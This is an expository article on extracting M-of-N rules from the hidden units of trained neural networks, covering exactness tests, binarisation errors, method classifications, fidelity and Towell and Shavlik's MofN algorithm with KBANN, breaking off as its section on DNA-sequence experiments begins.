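# M-of-N rules extracted from the hidden units of trained neural networks

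## What an M-of-N rule is and when a hidden unit is one

An M-of-N rule is an if-then rule whose conclusion holds when at least M of its N conditions are true. For example, "Diagnose the illness if the patient has at least three of these five symptoms" is a 3-of-5 rule. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used these rules to describe what single units inside trained neural networks compute.

A neural network is made of many small arithmetic units joined by numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. The trained network may classify new cases very well, but what it has learned is stored in hundreds or thousands of numbers, today often billions, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. Rule extraction is the attempt to restate the network, or part of it, as symbolic rules that a person can read. Zhou (2004), in *Rule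 Extraction*, traces the field to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant wrote a routine to explain the conclusions of a simple network that served as an expert system's knowledge base. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found a burst of methods in the 1990s, then a decline, then a revival as interest in interpreting networks returned.

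A program can extract rules from a unit by searching its incoming links for every combination strong enough to switch the unit on, and writing each combination as a separate rule. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed a pattern in these rules that brought the M-of-N form into this work. In their example, a unit has three equal positive links, from B, C and D, and one negative link of the same strength, from E. The search returns four rules, which reduce to the single rule 3 of {B, C, D, not E}. They built an algorithm, MofN (no hyphens), that looks for such rules directly.

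An M-of-N rule is a natural way to describe a hidden unit, since both add up evidence and compare the total with a threshold. The description isn't always exact, but we can specify when it is.

### Units, thresholds and literals

In a feed-forward network the units stand in layers. Input units hold the features of a case, output units hold the answer, and hidden units lie in between. Each hidden or output unit takes the activations of the units that feed it, multiplies each one by the weight on its link, and adds up the products. An activation function then turns this weighted sum into the unit's own activation. The simplest activation function is a step. A threshold unit with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and threshold $t$ outputs 1 when

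$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > t$$

and 0 otherwise. Many authors write the threshold as a bias, a constant that the unit adds to the sum, so that a bias of −9 means the same as a threshold of 9.

Networks trained by gradient descent rarely use step functions, because training uses the function's slope to adjust the weights. The networks of the 1990s mostly used the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the weighted sum minus the threshold. Its graph is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes such curves as continuous approximations of a threshold function. Nearly everything in M-of-N extraction relies on that approximation.

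A literal is a true-or-false condition or its negation. If input 3 can only be 0 or 1, then "$x_3$" is the literal that input 3 is 1, and "not $x_3$" is the literal that it is 0.

### The rule and its length

An M-of-N rule lists N literals and a whole number M. When M equals N, every literal has to be true and the rule is a plain "and". When M is 1, a single true literal is enough and the rule is a plain "or". The interesting rules lie between these extremes. (M = 0 gives a rule that always holds and M greater than N a rule that never does, which is occasionally handy, because some units are always on or always off.)

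Any M-of-N rule can be rewritten without counting. The rule 2-of-{a, b, not c} is true exactly when

(a and b) or (a and not c) or (b and not c)

is true. This is disjunctive normal form, or DNF, an "or" of "and" clauses. There is one clause for each way of choosing M literals out of N, and each clause has M literals in it, so the DNF contains

$$M\binom{N}{M}$$

literals. Here that is 2 × 3 = 6. For a 5-of-10 rule it is 5 × 252 = 1,260. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, take this count as their measure of how complex a rule is.

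The count slightly overstates the length needed, because DNF formulas are longer than necessary. Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh (2023), in *Generalizing conjunctive and disjunctive rule learning to learning m-of-n concepts*, get shorter formulas by allowing more nesting. An M-of-N rule holds if either M of the first N − 1 literals are true, or M − 1 of them are true and so is the last. Applying this step repeatedly gives "(a and b) or ((a or b) and c)" for 2-of-{a, b, c}, which has five literals instead of six. A 2-of-4 rule takes nine instead of twelve, but the formula is still harder to understand than "at least two of these four".

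### Turning a unit into a rule

We consider a threshold unit whose inputs are all exactly 0 or 1, and first assume that all its weights have the same size $w$, with $q$ of them negative. We replace each negatively weighted input with its negation and write $k$ for the number of literals that are then true.

Start from the case where no literal is true. Every positively weighted input is off and every negatively weighted input is on, so the weighted sum is $-qw$. Now make the literals true one at a time. Switching on a positive input adds $w$. Switching off a negative input removes a $-w$, which also adds $w$. So the sum is always $w(k-q)$, whichever literals happen to be true, and the unit fires when $w(k-q) > t$, that is, when $k > t/w + q$. The smallest whole number that satisfies this is

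$$M = \lfloor t/w \rfloor + q + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The unit *is* the rule "at least M of these literals", with no approximation anywhere. With weights 2, 2 and −2 and a threshold of 1, for instance, M is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

Some networks code "off" as −1 instead of 0. Each true literal then contributes $w$ and each false one $-w$, so the sum is $w(2k-N)$ and M becomes $\lfloor (N + t/w)/2 \rfloor + 1$. Setiono (2000), in *Extracting M-of-N rules from trained neural networks*, trained networks so that both inputs and weights were effectively −1 or 1, and remarked that extraction then "becomes trivial". It is trivial because the weights all have size 1, so the formula gives M directly from N and $t$.

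An M-of-N rule can always be converted to a unit by giving each plain literal a weight of 1 and each negated literal a weight of −1, and setting the threshold at $M - q - \tfrac12$, where $q$ is the number of negated literals. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, therefore calls an M-of-N rule a "weightless perceptron", a perceptron being a network with no hidden layer. Converting a unit to a rule can fail, because trained weights are hardly ever equal in magnitude.

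They don't have to be equal, though. They only have to be close enough that the differences never matter. Let $T$ be the threshold plus the sizes of all the negative weights. By the same argument as before, the unit fires exactly when the sizes of the weights on its true literals add up to more than $T$. Now propose a rule that keeps N of the literals and drops the rest. It matches the unit on every possible binary input if two conditions hold, and only then:

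- The M smallest kept weights (by size) sum to more than $T$. This is the weakest way to satisfy the rule, with every dropped literal false, and the unit must still fire.
- The M − 1 largest kept weights, plus all the dropped weights, sum to at most $T$. This is the strongest case in which the rule falls short, and the unit must stay off.

Consider a unit with weights 2.1, 1.9 and −2.0 and a threshold of 1. Here $T$ is 1 + 2.0 = 3. Keep all three literals and try M = 2. The two smallest weights give 1.9 + 2.0 = 3.9, which is more than 3, and the single largest gives 2.1, which is less. So the unit is exactly 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, not $x_3$}, and going through the eight possible inputs confirms it:

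| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Weighted sum | True literals | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | off |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 2 | on |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 2 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | off |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 3 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | on |

The test takes little computation. Replacing a kept literal with a dropped one that has a larger weight never makes either condition harder to meet, so for each N, only the N literals with the largest weights need checking. That leaves one rule to check for each pair of M and N, or 5,050 rules for a unit with 100 inputs.

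The second condition also shows how weak links omitted from a rule can together make it wrong. If the same unit has nine extra inputs that the rule omits, each with a weight of 0.1, the worst case is 2.1 + 0.9 = 3.0, which is still not more than $T$, so the rule stays exact. A tenth such input makes the rule inexact. When $x_1$, $x_3$ and all ten small inputs are on, the weighted sum is 1.1 and the unit fires, although only one of the listed literals is true. Towell and Shavlik wrote that extracted rules can fire when the unit doesn't and fail to fire when it does, usually because of the cumulative effect of low-weight links that the rules omit.

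Some hidden units don't fit any choice of M and N. For example, a unit with weights 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5 computes "$x_1$ or ($x_2$ and $x_3$)", because the first input is enough on its own, while the other two have to be on together. All three inputs matter, so a rule would have to list all three. But an M-of-N rule treats its literals as interchangeable, and $x_1$ is not interchangeable with the other two. With M = 1 the rule fires wrongly on $x_2$ alone, and with M = 2 it misses $x_1$ alone. Listing $x_1$ twice, as in 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$}, would work, but only because the repetition gives $x_1$ its weight of 2 again.

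Craven gives a slightly larger example of a unit that is not exactly an M-of-N rule, without presenting it as such. The unit has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, and it yields three "and" rules that together are equivalent to "$x_1$ and 2-of-{$x_2$, $x_3$, not $x_5$}". The nearest single M-of-N rule is 3-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, not $x_5$}, which is wrong in only one of the sixteen settings of the four inputs that matter, when $x_1$ is false and the other three literals are true. A unit can therefore fail the exactness test and still be very close to an M-of-N rule. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on how often the exceptional case occurs.

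Nested M-of-N rules can, in principle, express what a single rule cannot. Alexander and Mozer, who developed an M-of-N extraction method in the mid-1990s, also found behaviour that a simple M-of-N rule could not capture, and by Craven's account their method could also fit sets of nested M-of-N expressions to a unit. Odense observes that layers of M-of-N rules can express any formula of propositional logic. Once the formula is in DNF, each "and" clause becomes an N-of-N rule, and a 1-of-N rule takes their results as its inputs. No single M-of-N rule or threshold unit can express exclusive-or ("one or the other but not both"), but three M-of-N rules in two layers can.

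Networks with suitably restricted weights already have this layered form. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a Boolean network as one that uses only step activations, with every weight and bias equal to −1, 0 or 1. The zero weights drop out, the others all have size 1, and the formula above turns every unit into an M-of-N rule. The paper also repeats the folklore result that Boolean circuits and Boolean networks translate efficiently into each other, so the restriction doesn't limit what a network can represent. However, a restricted network may need more units to compute the same function, which gives a person more rules to read.

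### What binarisation loses

The account so far assumes inputs of exactly 0 or 1. The features of a case may well be binary, but the activations of a hidden layer usually aren't, so a unit in the next layer receives numbers such as 0.6 or 0.13. To write a rule for that unit, one has to binarise its inputs by picking a cut-off for each activation and replacing the number with true or false according to which side it falls on.

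The earlier unit has weights 2.1, 1.9 and −2.0 and threshold 1. If its inputs are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4 and the cut-off is 0.5, then $x_1$ counts as true and $x_2$ and $x_3$ as false. Two of the literals in 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, not $x_3$} hold, so the rule gives "on". But the weighted sum is 1.26 + 0.19 − 0.80 = 0.65, so the unit is off. The opposite error occurs with inputs of 0.45, 0.45 and 0. Only one literal is true, so the rule gives "off", but the sum is 1.8 and the unit is on. The rule passed the exactness test by a wide margin. The errors come from the cut-off, which in the first case treats 0.6 as 1 and 0.4 as 0.

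The rule and this unit agree as long as every input is below 0.23 or above 0.77. If the inputs come from similar logistic units, they can fall between those limits. In the closest cases in the table above, where the weighted sum is 0.9 below or above the threshold, a logistic version of this unit would output 0.29 or 0.71.

Towell and Shavlik explicitly assumed that every unit in the trained network is near 1 or near 0. They considered this a mild assumption, because a small change to the logistic function makes it more like a step. (Multiplying $z$ by 5 changes the 0.29 and 0.71 to 0.01 and 0.99.) Craven was less comfortable with the assumption, and argued that hidden units in trained networks often make use of graded activations, in which case describing a unit as on or off leaves out part of what it passes on. The two positions are compatible. Steepening the curve brings a network closer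 to its rules, but it also changes the network, and someone who wants to understand the network they already have can't assume that its units are near 0 or 1. The rectified linear units common in later networks make the problem worse, since they output zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones, so their activations have no upper level to settle at.

The number of errors also depends on the cut-off. Halfway is the obvious choice for a logistic unit, but the cut-off can instead be fitted to data, for example by choosing the value that gives the most information about the network's output. A better cut-off makes errors rarer but can't always eliminate them, because two inputs on the same side of it still count as the same.

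*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes rule extraction after training, including Towell and Shavlik's, as approximating a continuous model by a symbolic one, with an "irreducible fidelity gap" between them. It contrasts this with networks built so that a formula can be read from them exactly. This criticism is fair for hidden layers with graded activations, but it doesn't apply to a threshold unit that takes binary inputs and passes the test above, because the extracted rule matches that unit exactly.

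### Decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic methods

Working out rules for each unit and then combining them is only one way to extract rules from a network. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed a classification of the methods that is still the standard one. The survey was motivated by the concern that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their decisions. Its classification compares methods by the form of the rules, how far the method examines the network's internal structure, whether it carries over to other networks, the quality of the rules, and how much computation the algorithm needs. Later authors have mostly used the second criterion, which divides the methods into three kinds.

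Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit and then join them into rules that lead from inputs to outputs. They need the weights and, usually, the activations. Their rules can describe the network's mechanism by stating the conditions under which a unit switches on, and for a threshold unit with binary inputs, such a rule can be proved correct. However, these methods depend on assumptions about the network. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) argues that methods descended from Towell and Shavlik's need hidden units with a hard threshold or something close to it, and that decompositional methods don't carry over between types of network. Craven adds that a trained network often spreads one learned feature over many hidden units, so a correct rule for one of those units may have no clear meaning to a reader.

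Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record its outputs, and learn rules that reproduce those outputs. The best-known example is TREPAN, an algorithm introduced in Craven's thesis that builds decision trees with M-of-N rules as the tests. These methods only need to query the network, so they work on any classifier, including ones that aren't networks. But the rules they learn support claims only about the network's behaviour. A rule can match every recorded output even if the network computes those outputs differently, so a match doesn't show how the network works. Odense asks how anyone could be certain that explanations that ignore a model's structure reflect its actual reasoning.

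Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. They examine the hidden units, as decompositional methods do, but their rules relate inputs directly to outputs and don't describe any particular hidden unit.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear in practice. Zhou lists Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis as pedagogical, presumably because its rules connect inputs to outputs, but on the definitions above it looks eclectic. As Craven describes it, the method tests a candidate rule (M-of-N rules included) by working out what range of activation each unit in the network could have if the rule's conditions held, which requires the weights. *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) later extended the scheme and, by Zhou's account, added a "compositional" category, mainly for methods that extract finite-state machines from recurrent networks.

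The main division, between pedagogical and decompositional methods, is still in use. *Bern2Edge* (2026), a paper on compiling networks for small devices, classes TREPAN as pedagogical and DeepRED and ECLAIRE, two methods for deep networks, as decompositional. A decompositional method need not produce M-of-N rules, since DeepRED describes hidden layers with decision trees, and a pedagogical method such as TREPAN can produce them.

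Craven calls unit-by-unit methods "local" and input-to-output methods "global". This differs from current writing on interpretability, where "local" usually describes an explanation of the network's answer to one particular input.

### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share on which they give the correct answer. In Zhou's notation, with $f_R$ for the rules, $f_N$ for the network and $h$ for the truth,

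$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq h(x)].$$

Papers don't always distinguish accuracy from fidelity. Odense and d'Avila Garcez, for example, use "accuracy" for a rule's agreement with the network, which is its fidelity.

Accuracy and fidelity can conflict. When the network gets an input wrong, rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy. But if a network is right on 90% of cases and the rules agree with it on 95%, the accuracy of the rules could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. Several researchers have reported rules that were more accurate than the network they came from. Zhou thinks such rules help someone who wants an accurate and readable classifier, but not someone who wants to know how the network works, because rules that are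 more accurate than the network don't describe it. Zhou would drop fidelity from the evaluation in the first case and accuracy in the second. That seems right, and it means that a claim to have explained a hidden unit should be judged by fidelity.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs are counted. The unit with weights 2, 1 and 1 disagrees with 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$} only when $x_1$ alone is on. The rule's fidelity is 87.5% over all eight inputs, 100% on a dataset where that combination never occurs, and 50% on one where it makes up half the cases. Fidelity measured on test data therefore depends on how often each input occurs there, whereas the exactness test covers every binary input. High fidelity for single units also does not guarantee high fidelity for the whole network. If ten units have rules that are each wrong on 1% of inputs, then for up to 10% of inputs, at least one rule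 is wrong. In a deep network, errors from one layer's rules also become errors in the inputs to the next layer's rules.

Comprehensibility is the hardest of the three to measure. It is usually approximated by size, meaning the number of rules and the number of antecedents (conditions in the "if" part) per rule. M-of-N rules show how rough this measure is. A 5-of-10 rule is one rule with ten antecedents, but it can also be written out as 252 rules with five antecedents each, so the same logical content gets very different scores. The short form is clearly easier to read when the rule is small, but a short rule can still be hard to understand. Odense mentions a 37-of-106 rule as one that a person is unlikely to follow easily. It fits on a few lines, but more than $10^{28}$ different combinations of 37 literals satisfy it.

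## The MofN algorithm: grouping similar weights instead of searching every subset

Before MofN, extraction programs relied on subset search, which finds sets of links strong enough to switch a unit on regardless of its other inputs and writes a separate "and" rule for each set. Saito and Nakano used this approach in 1988 in a system for medical diagnosis. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) presented another version, the KT algorithm, which finds disconfirming rules as well as confirming ones. Fu tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, SUBSET, to compare with MofN. They called it a "straw man", but they considered subset algorithms the state of the art in the published literature.

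The unit with links from B, C, D and E, which gave Towell and Shavlik the idea for MofN, is a convenient one to search. Its weights are all the same size and only E's is negative, so let them be 2, 2, 2 and −2, with a threshold of 3. The simplest program tries single links, then pairs, then larger sets. No single link is enough. Neither is any pair: with B and C on, for example, E may be on too and pull the sum down to 2. Three literals are always enough. If B, C and D are on, the sum is at least 4, and if B and C are on and E is off, it is again at least 4. The set of all four literals also works, so the program has found five rules. It deletes the four-literal rule, which the shorter ones already cover, and returns the rest:

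- A if B and C and D
- A if B and C and not E
- A if B and D and not E
- A if C and D and not E

These are all the ways of choosing three literals from B, C, D and not E, so they reduce to 3 of {B, C, D, not E}. Towell and Shavlik expected M-of-N rules to be useful both because they often saw this pattern in SUBSET's output and because of earlier research. Fisher and McKusick found in 1989 that neural networks are good at learning M-of-N concepts, and Murphy and Pazzani found in 1991 that a bias towards such concepts helps decision trees.

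Subset search takes too much computation when a unit has many links. A unit with $n$ links has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of links, which is 15 in this example, about a million for 20 links and more than $10^{30}$ for 100. *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) pointed out that the list of rules can itself be exponentially long, so a more efficient search can only help to a limited extent. For example, a unit that computes a 10-of-20 rule needs 184,756 "and" rules, however they are found.

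Every working program therefore limited the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four antecedents per rule and, according to *Understanding the data*, a set of notes on rule extraction, considered only conditions that occurred in the training set. Fu limited the depth of the search and used the weights to prune it. Even with at most four antecedents per rule, Saito and Nakano got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik thought the method "may drown researchers in a sea of rules".

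A cap on antecedents can also make the search miss rules. If a unit needs five true literals before it fires, a program with a cap of four finds no rule for it. Towell and Shavlik objected that a cap suited to one problem may not suit another, and that for one of their own problems the smallest safe cap could have required considering more than 100,000 sets.

SUBSET limits the number of rules instead. It first collects up to $\beta_p$ sets of positive links whose summed weights exceed the threshold. For each set, it looks for up to $\beta_n$ small sets of negative links that could cancel the surplus over the threshold. In the four-link unit, B and C give a sum of 4, which is only 1 above the threshold, so E can switch the unit off and the rule needs "not E". With B, C and D, the surplus is 3, which is more than E can cancel, so the rule leaves E out. This procedure can produce up to $\beta_p(1+\beta_n)$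 rules for each unit. With the settings Towell and Shavlik chose, it produced about 300 rules for each network they trained on real data, and they wrote that matching the networks more closely would generally take many more.

### KBANN, the source of the networks

MofN avoids most of this search, but Towell and Shavlik designed it for networks that an algorithm called KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) builds from a set of rules. KBANN is part of the 1990s research on theory refinement, which Mooney and Shavlik later reviewed. In theory refinement, people write roughly correct rules, and a learning algorithm revises them to fit examples. KBANN turns the rules into a network so that ordinary network training can revise them, and MofN turns the trained network back into rules.

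In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik describe how KBANN translates rules into a network. The rules' starting facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and final conclusions become output units. For an "and" rule, KBANN gives each plain antecedent a link of weight $\omega$ and each negated antecedent a link of weight $-\omega$. It sets the threshold to $(P - \tfrac12)\omega$, where $P$ is the number of plain antecedents. Towell and Shavlik used $\omega = 4$ because it worked well in practice.

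The rule "A if B, C, D and not E" thus becomes a unit with weights 4, 4, 4 and −4 and a threshold of 10. When all four literals are true, the weighted sum is 12, and when any of them fails, it is at most 8. By the conversion formula, this unit is the rule 4 of {B, C, D, not E}. If training lowered only the threshold, to 6, the unit would become 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, so training can loosen an "and" rule into an M-of-N rule by changing a single number.

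When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule with more than one antecedent a separate hidden unit, and joins these units with an "or" unit, whose threshold is $\omega/2$. Towell and Shavlik explain the extra units with the example of a conclusion Y that follows either from facts 1, 2 and 3 together or from facts 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. A single unit could not compute this from all seven links, whatever its weights. The weights on links 1 to 3 would have to sum to more than the threshold, as would those on links 4 to 7, so all seven would sum to more than twice the threshold. If the same links are divided into {1, 2, 4, 5} and {3, 6, 7}, at least one of these groups must also sum to more than the threshold, so the unit would fire in a case where neither rule holds.

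To let the network learn what the rules left out, KBANN adds input units for features the rules never mention and links of weight zero between neighbouring layers. The user can also ask for extra hidden units. KBANN then shifts every weight by a tiny random amount, and backpropagation, the standard method of training by gradient descent, adjusts the network to fit a set of classified examples. The network starts with confident answers, right or wrong, and training with the usual squared-error measure would hardly correct the confident mistakes. Towell and Shavlik instead used cross-entropy, which reduces this problem.

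This history matters for extraction. Before training, the links into a KBANN unit come in just a few sizes: 4, −4 and almost 0. Training moves them, but according to Towell and Shavlik it tends to leave them in loose clusters. An ordinary network starts with small random weights and has no such groups to begin with. Shavlik accordingly wrote that the method works well only on knowledge-based networks, since it needs weights that fall into a few groups. (Later researchers trained networks specifically to have equal weights.)

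### What MofN assumes about the trained network

Towell and Shavlik assume that every unit is nearly on or nearly off, and that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged.

If units are almost fully on or off, each link carries either its full weight or nothing, so a program can find a unit's rule from the weights alone. Activations are also never negative, so a positive link can contribute only a plain literal and a negative link only a negated one. The program therefore has two choices for each link (use its literal or leave it out) instead of three.

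KBANN's starting weights only roughly satisfy this assumption. In the unit with threshold 10, a sum of 12 gives a logistic activation of 0.88 and a sum of 8 gives 0.12. If three units at 0.88 and one at 0.12 feed another unit of the same form, its weighted sum is only about 10.1. Under the rules, this unit should be on, but its activation is only 0.52. To deal with this problem, MofN steepens the activation function during extraction.

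The assumption about meanings is there to help the reader. KBANN's hidden units take their names from the original rules, and MofN reuses those names. If the unit named "contact" has come to detect something else, a rule can still correctly describe when it fires, but the name will mislead readers. Towell and Shavlik published the first version of the algorithm, then called NofM, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* in 1991. They wrote that their examination of trained networks validated both assumptions. By 1993, they reported that meanings were usually quite stable, but noted that Richard Sutton's work suggested this might not hold in general.

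They also described how meanings shift. If the original rules lack a concept that the task requires, training changes an existing unit to represent it. They suggested that the system should at least flag such rules for review. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, instead extracted rules for newly constructed features as well as revised versions of the original rules. New units can represent a missing concept, but they have no names, so a person has to work out what each one means from its rule.

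### The six steps

MofN replaces the search over single links with a search over groups of links. Links of similar weight count as interchangeable, and all that matters is how many in each group are on. The algorithm does the following for every hidden and output unit:

1. Cluster the links by weight.
2. Give every link in a cluster the cluster's average weight.
3. Eliminate clusters that don't affect whether the unit fires.
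4. Retrain the thresholds, keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold.
6. Remove the weights and thresholds from the rules where possible.

Towell and Shavlik illustrate the steps with a unit Z that has seven incoming links. In the 1991 figure, one of the links from A, C and F has a weight of 6.2 and the other two have weights of 6.0. Two of the links from B, D, E and G have weights of 1.2 and the other two have weights of 1.0.

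The program starts with each link in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, until no two are closer than 0.25. Here it merges the equal weights first. The 6.2 is 0.2 away from the 6.0s, so it joins them, and the 1.2s and 1.0s merge for the same reason. The two remaining clusters are about 5 apart, so the merging stops. Averaging the weights in each cluster then gives A, C and F a weight of 6.1 each and the other four links a weight of 1.1.

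The program next checks by arithmetic whether a cluster can ever make a difference. All four small links together contribute 4.4. Shavlik goes through the cases:

- If none or one of A, C and F is on, the sum is at most 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5.
- If two or three of them are on, the sum is at least 6.1 + 6.1 = 12.2.

Dropping the small cluster is safe if the threshold is at least 10.5 and less than 12.2, since the unit fires only when the sum exceeds the threshold. The threshold is 10.9 in the 1991 figure and 11 in Shavlik's version of it, so the cluster can go, and the unit is 2 of {A, C, F}. With a threshold of 10, the rule would be wrong when A and all four small links are on, because their sum of 10.5 would make the unit fire. With a threshold of 12.5, A and C would not be enough by themselves, and the small links would matter again.

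That calculation uses the averaged weights, but the result also holds for the original ones. The exactness test requires the sum of the two smallest large weights, 6.0 + 6.0 = 12.0, to exceed the threshold, and the sum of the largest weight and the four small ones, 6.2 + 4.4 = 10.6, not to exceed it. Thresholds of 10.9 and 11 both meet these conditions. The extracted rule therefore agrees with the original unit on every binary input in this example, though MofN doesn't guarantee this in general.

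The arithmetic check resembles SUBSET, as Towell and Shavlik acknowledge, but it involves far fewer cases. A cluster of $k$ equal links can contribute only $k + 1$ different totals, depending on how many of the links are on. The seven-link unit has 4 × 5 = 20 combinations of totals, compared with 128 combinations of individual links.

Often a cluster could change the unit's output in principle but rarely or never does. For these cases MofN has a heuristic test. It runs every training example through the clustered network, sets the input from each cluster to zero in turn, and watches whether the receiving unit switches between on and off. If a cluster never causes a switch on any example, the program removes it. (The 1991 version checked whether the example remained correctly classified, which is a looser requirement, since a unit can change without changing the final answer.)

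This test can remove a cluster that matters. In the seven-link unit with a threshold of 10, the small links make a difference only if exactly one large link and all four small ones are on. If no training example has that combination, the test removes the small cluster, and the rule will be wrong if the combination appears later. The test may also remove two clusters when the unit needs one of them. Suppose either cluster is enough to keep the unit on, and both are on in every example where it fires. Removing one at a time never changes the unit, so if the program restores each cluster before testing the next, it treats neither as necessary and removes both. It is unclear from Towell and Shavlik's description whether the program restores them.

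Averaging and elimination change the sums, so the network can now make many more errors than it did at the end of training. To reduce these errors, MofN runs backpropagation again with the weights frozen, so that only the thresholds can change. At the same time, it multiplies the slope of the logistic function by 5 or more to bring the units close to true or false. The seven-link unit doesn't need this retraining because, with the small cluster gone, any threshold from 6.1 up to (but not including) 12.2 gives the same rule.

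### From a weighted sum to M-of-N rules

At this point each unit has a threshold and a few groups of equally weighted links, which MofN writes as a rule. For the seven-link unit the rule is "Z if 6.1 × (number true of A, C, F) > 10.9", which simplifies to "Z if 2 of {A, C, F}". Towell and Shavlik say that the weighted rules "exactly re-express the network". This is true of the network after clustering, elimination and retraining, provided its units behave like step functions, but not necessarily of the originally trained network.

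Their other example shows what happens when two clusters survive. The unit A fires when

$$10.0 < 5.1 \times n\{B, C, D, E\} + 3.5 \times n\{X, Y, Z\},$$

where $n$ stands for the number of true literals in the set. To simplify this, the program goes through the possible counts and computes the right-hand side:

| True in {B, C, D, E} | None of X, Y, Z | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
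| 0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 17.2 | 20.7 |

With two or more of the heavier literals true, the sum always passes 10. With one, it takes two of the lighter ones as well, and with none it takes all three. That gives three rules:

- A if 2 of {B, C, D, E}
- A if 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}
- A if X and Y and Z

Written as plain "and" rules, the same unit would need 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 of them.

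The example also shows that averaging even slightly different weights can change when a unit fires. Two of the heavier literals exceed the threshold by only 0.2. If that cluster had started as two links of 5.0 and two of 5.2, with the same threshold, the original unit would have stayed off with only the two weaker links on, because their sum of 10.0 doesn't exceed 10.0. The averaged unit would fire. Retraining the threshold can't fix this, because every pair from the cluster has the same sum after averaging, so no threshold can exclude only the weakest pair.

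Replacing one weighted rule with several simpler ones may not make a unit easier to read, because the reader has more rules to keep in mind. MofN therefore does it only if five or fewer rules are enough, and otherwise leaves the weights in place. The 1991 version kept the weighted form whenever the scan returned several combinations. In both versions, some of MofN's output consists of weighted sums with fewer distinct weights than before, rather than M-of-N rules. Towell and Shavlik concede that SUBSET's individual rules are often easier to understand than MofN's, but argue that MofN's rule sets are usually easier to understand as a whole, because SUBSET's are much larger and repetitive.

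### Which steps use data

MofN is a standard example of decompositional extraction, but it needs examples to run the heuristic elimination test and retrain the thresholds. Clustering, averaging, the arithmetic elimination check, and writing and simplifying the rules need only the weights and thresholds.

The heuristic test uses data to examine how units inside the network behave, so it can only cover situations that occur in the training set. Retraining uses data to change what the network computes. Towell and Shavlik mention no targets for retraining other than the correct answers. If those are the targets, the thresholds move towards solving the task instead of imitating the network as it was before retraining. This suits theory refinement, which aims for better rules, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know what the trained network was doing, because part of what the rules contain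 may have been introduced during extraction.

### Running cost

Let $u$ be the number of units, $l$ the average number of links into a unit and $n$ the number of training examples. Towell and Shavlik calculate that clustering takes time proportional to $ul^2$, elimination takes time proportional to $nul$, and the other steps apart from retraining take time proportional to $ul$. They couldn't give an exact figure for retraining because it uses backpropagation, but they cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that backpropagation usually takes time proportional to $(ul)^3$. They describe MofN as approximately cubic in the number of links per unit, while SUBSET is exponential. The cubic term presumably comes from retraining, since the other steps are at most quadratic in $l$.

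In practice the retraining is quicker than that, because the network usually has less than a tenth of its original links by then and only the thresholds can change. Even without this speedup, going from 20 links to 40 multiplies a cubic running time by only 8, compared with about a million for the exponential running time of subset search.

These savings depend on the weights falling into groups. Suppose a unit has 20 links and a program checks every combination of cluster totals. Two clusters of ten give 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, and five clusters of four give 3,125. If no two weights are close enough to merge, each link is its own cluster, and there are 1,048,576 combinations, as many as in subset search.

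## How MofN performed on DNA sequences and the MONK's problems

Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on two problems from molecular biology and then on two artificial ones. The biological problems were among the few that came with a roughly correct set of rules and a collection of classified examples, both of which KBANN needs.

### The DNA tasks and the rival methods

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA where the protein RNA polymerase binds to start expressing a gene. A splice junction is a boundary between an intron, which is DNA the cell discards when it makes a protein, and an exon, which is DNA it keeps.

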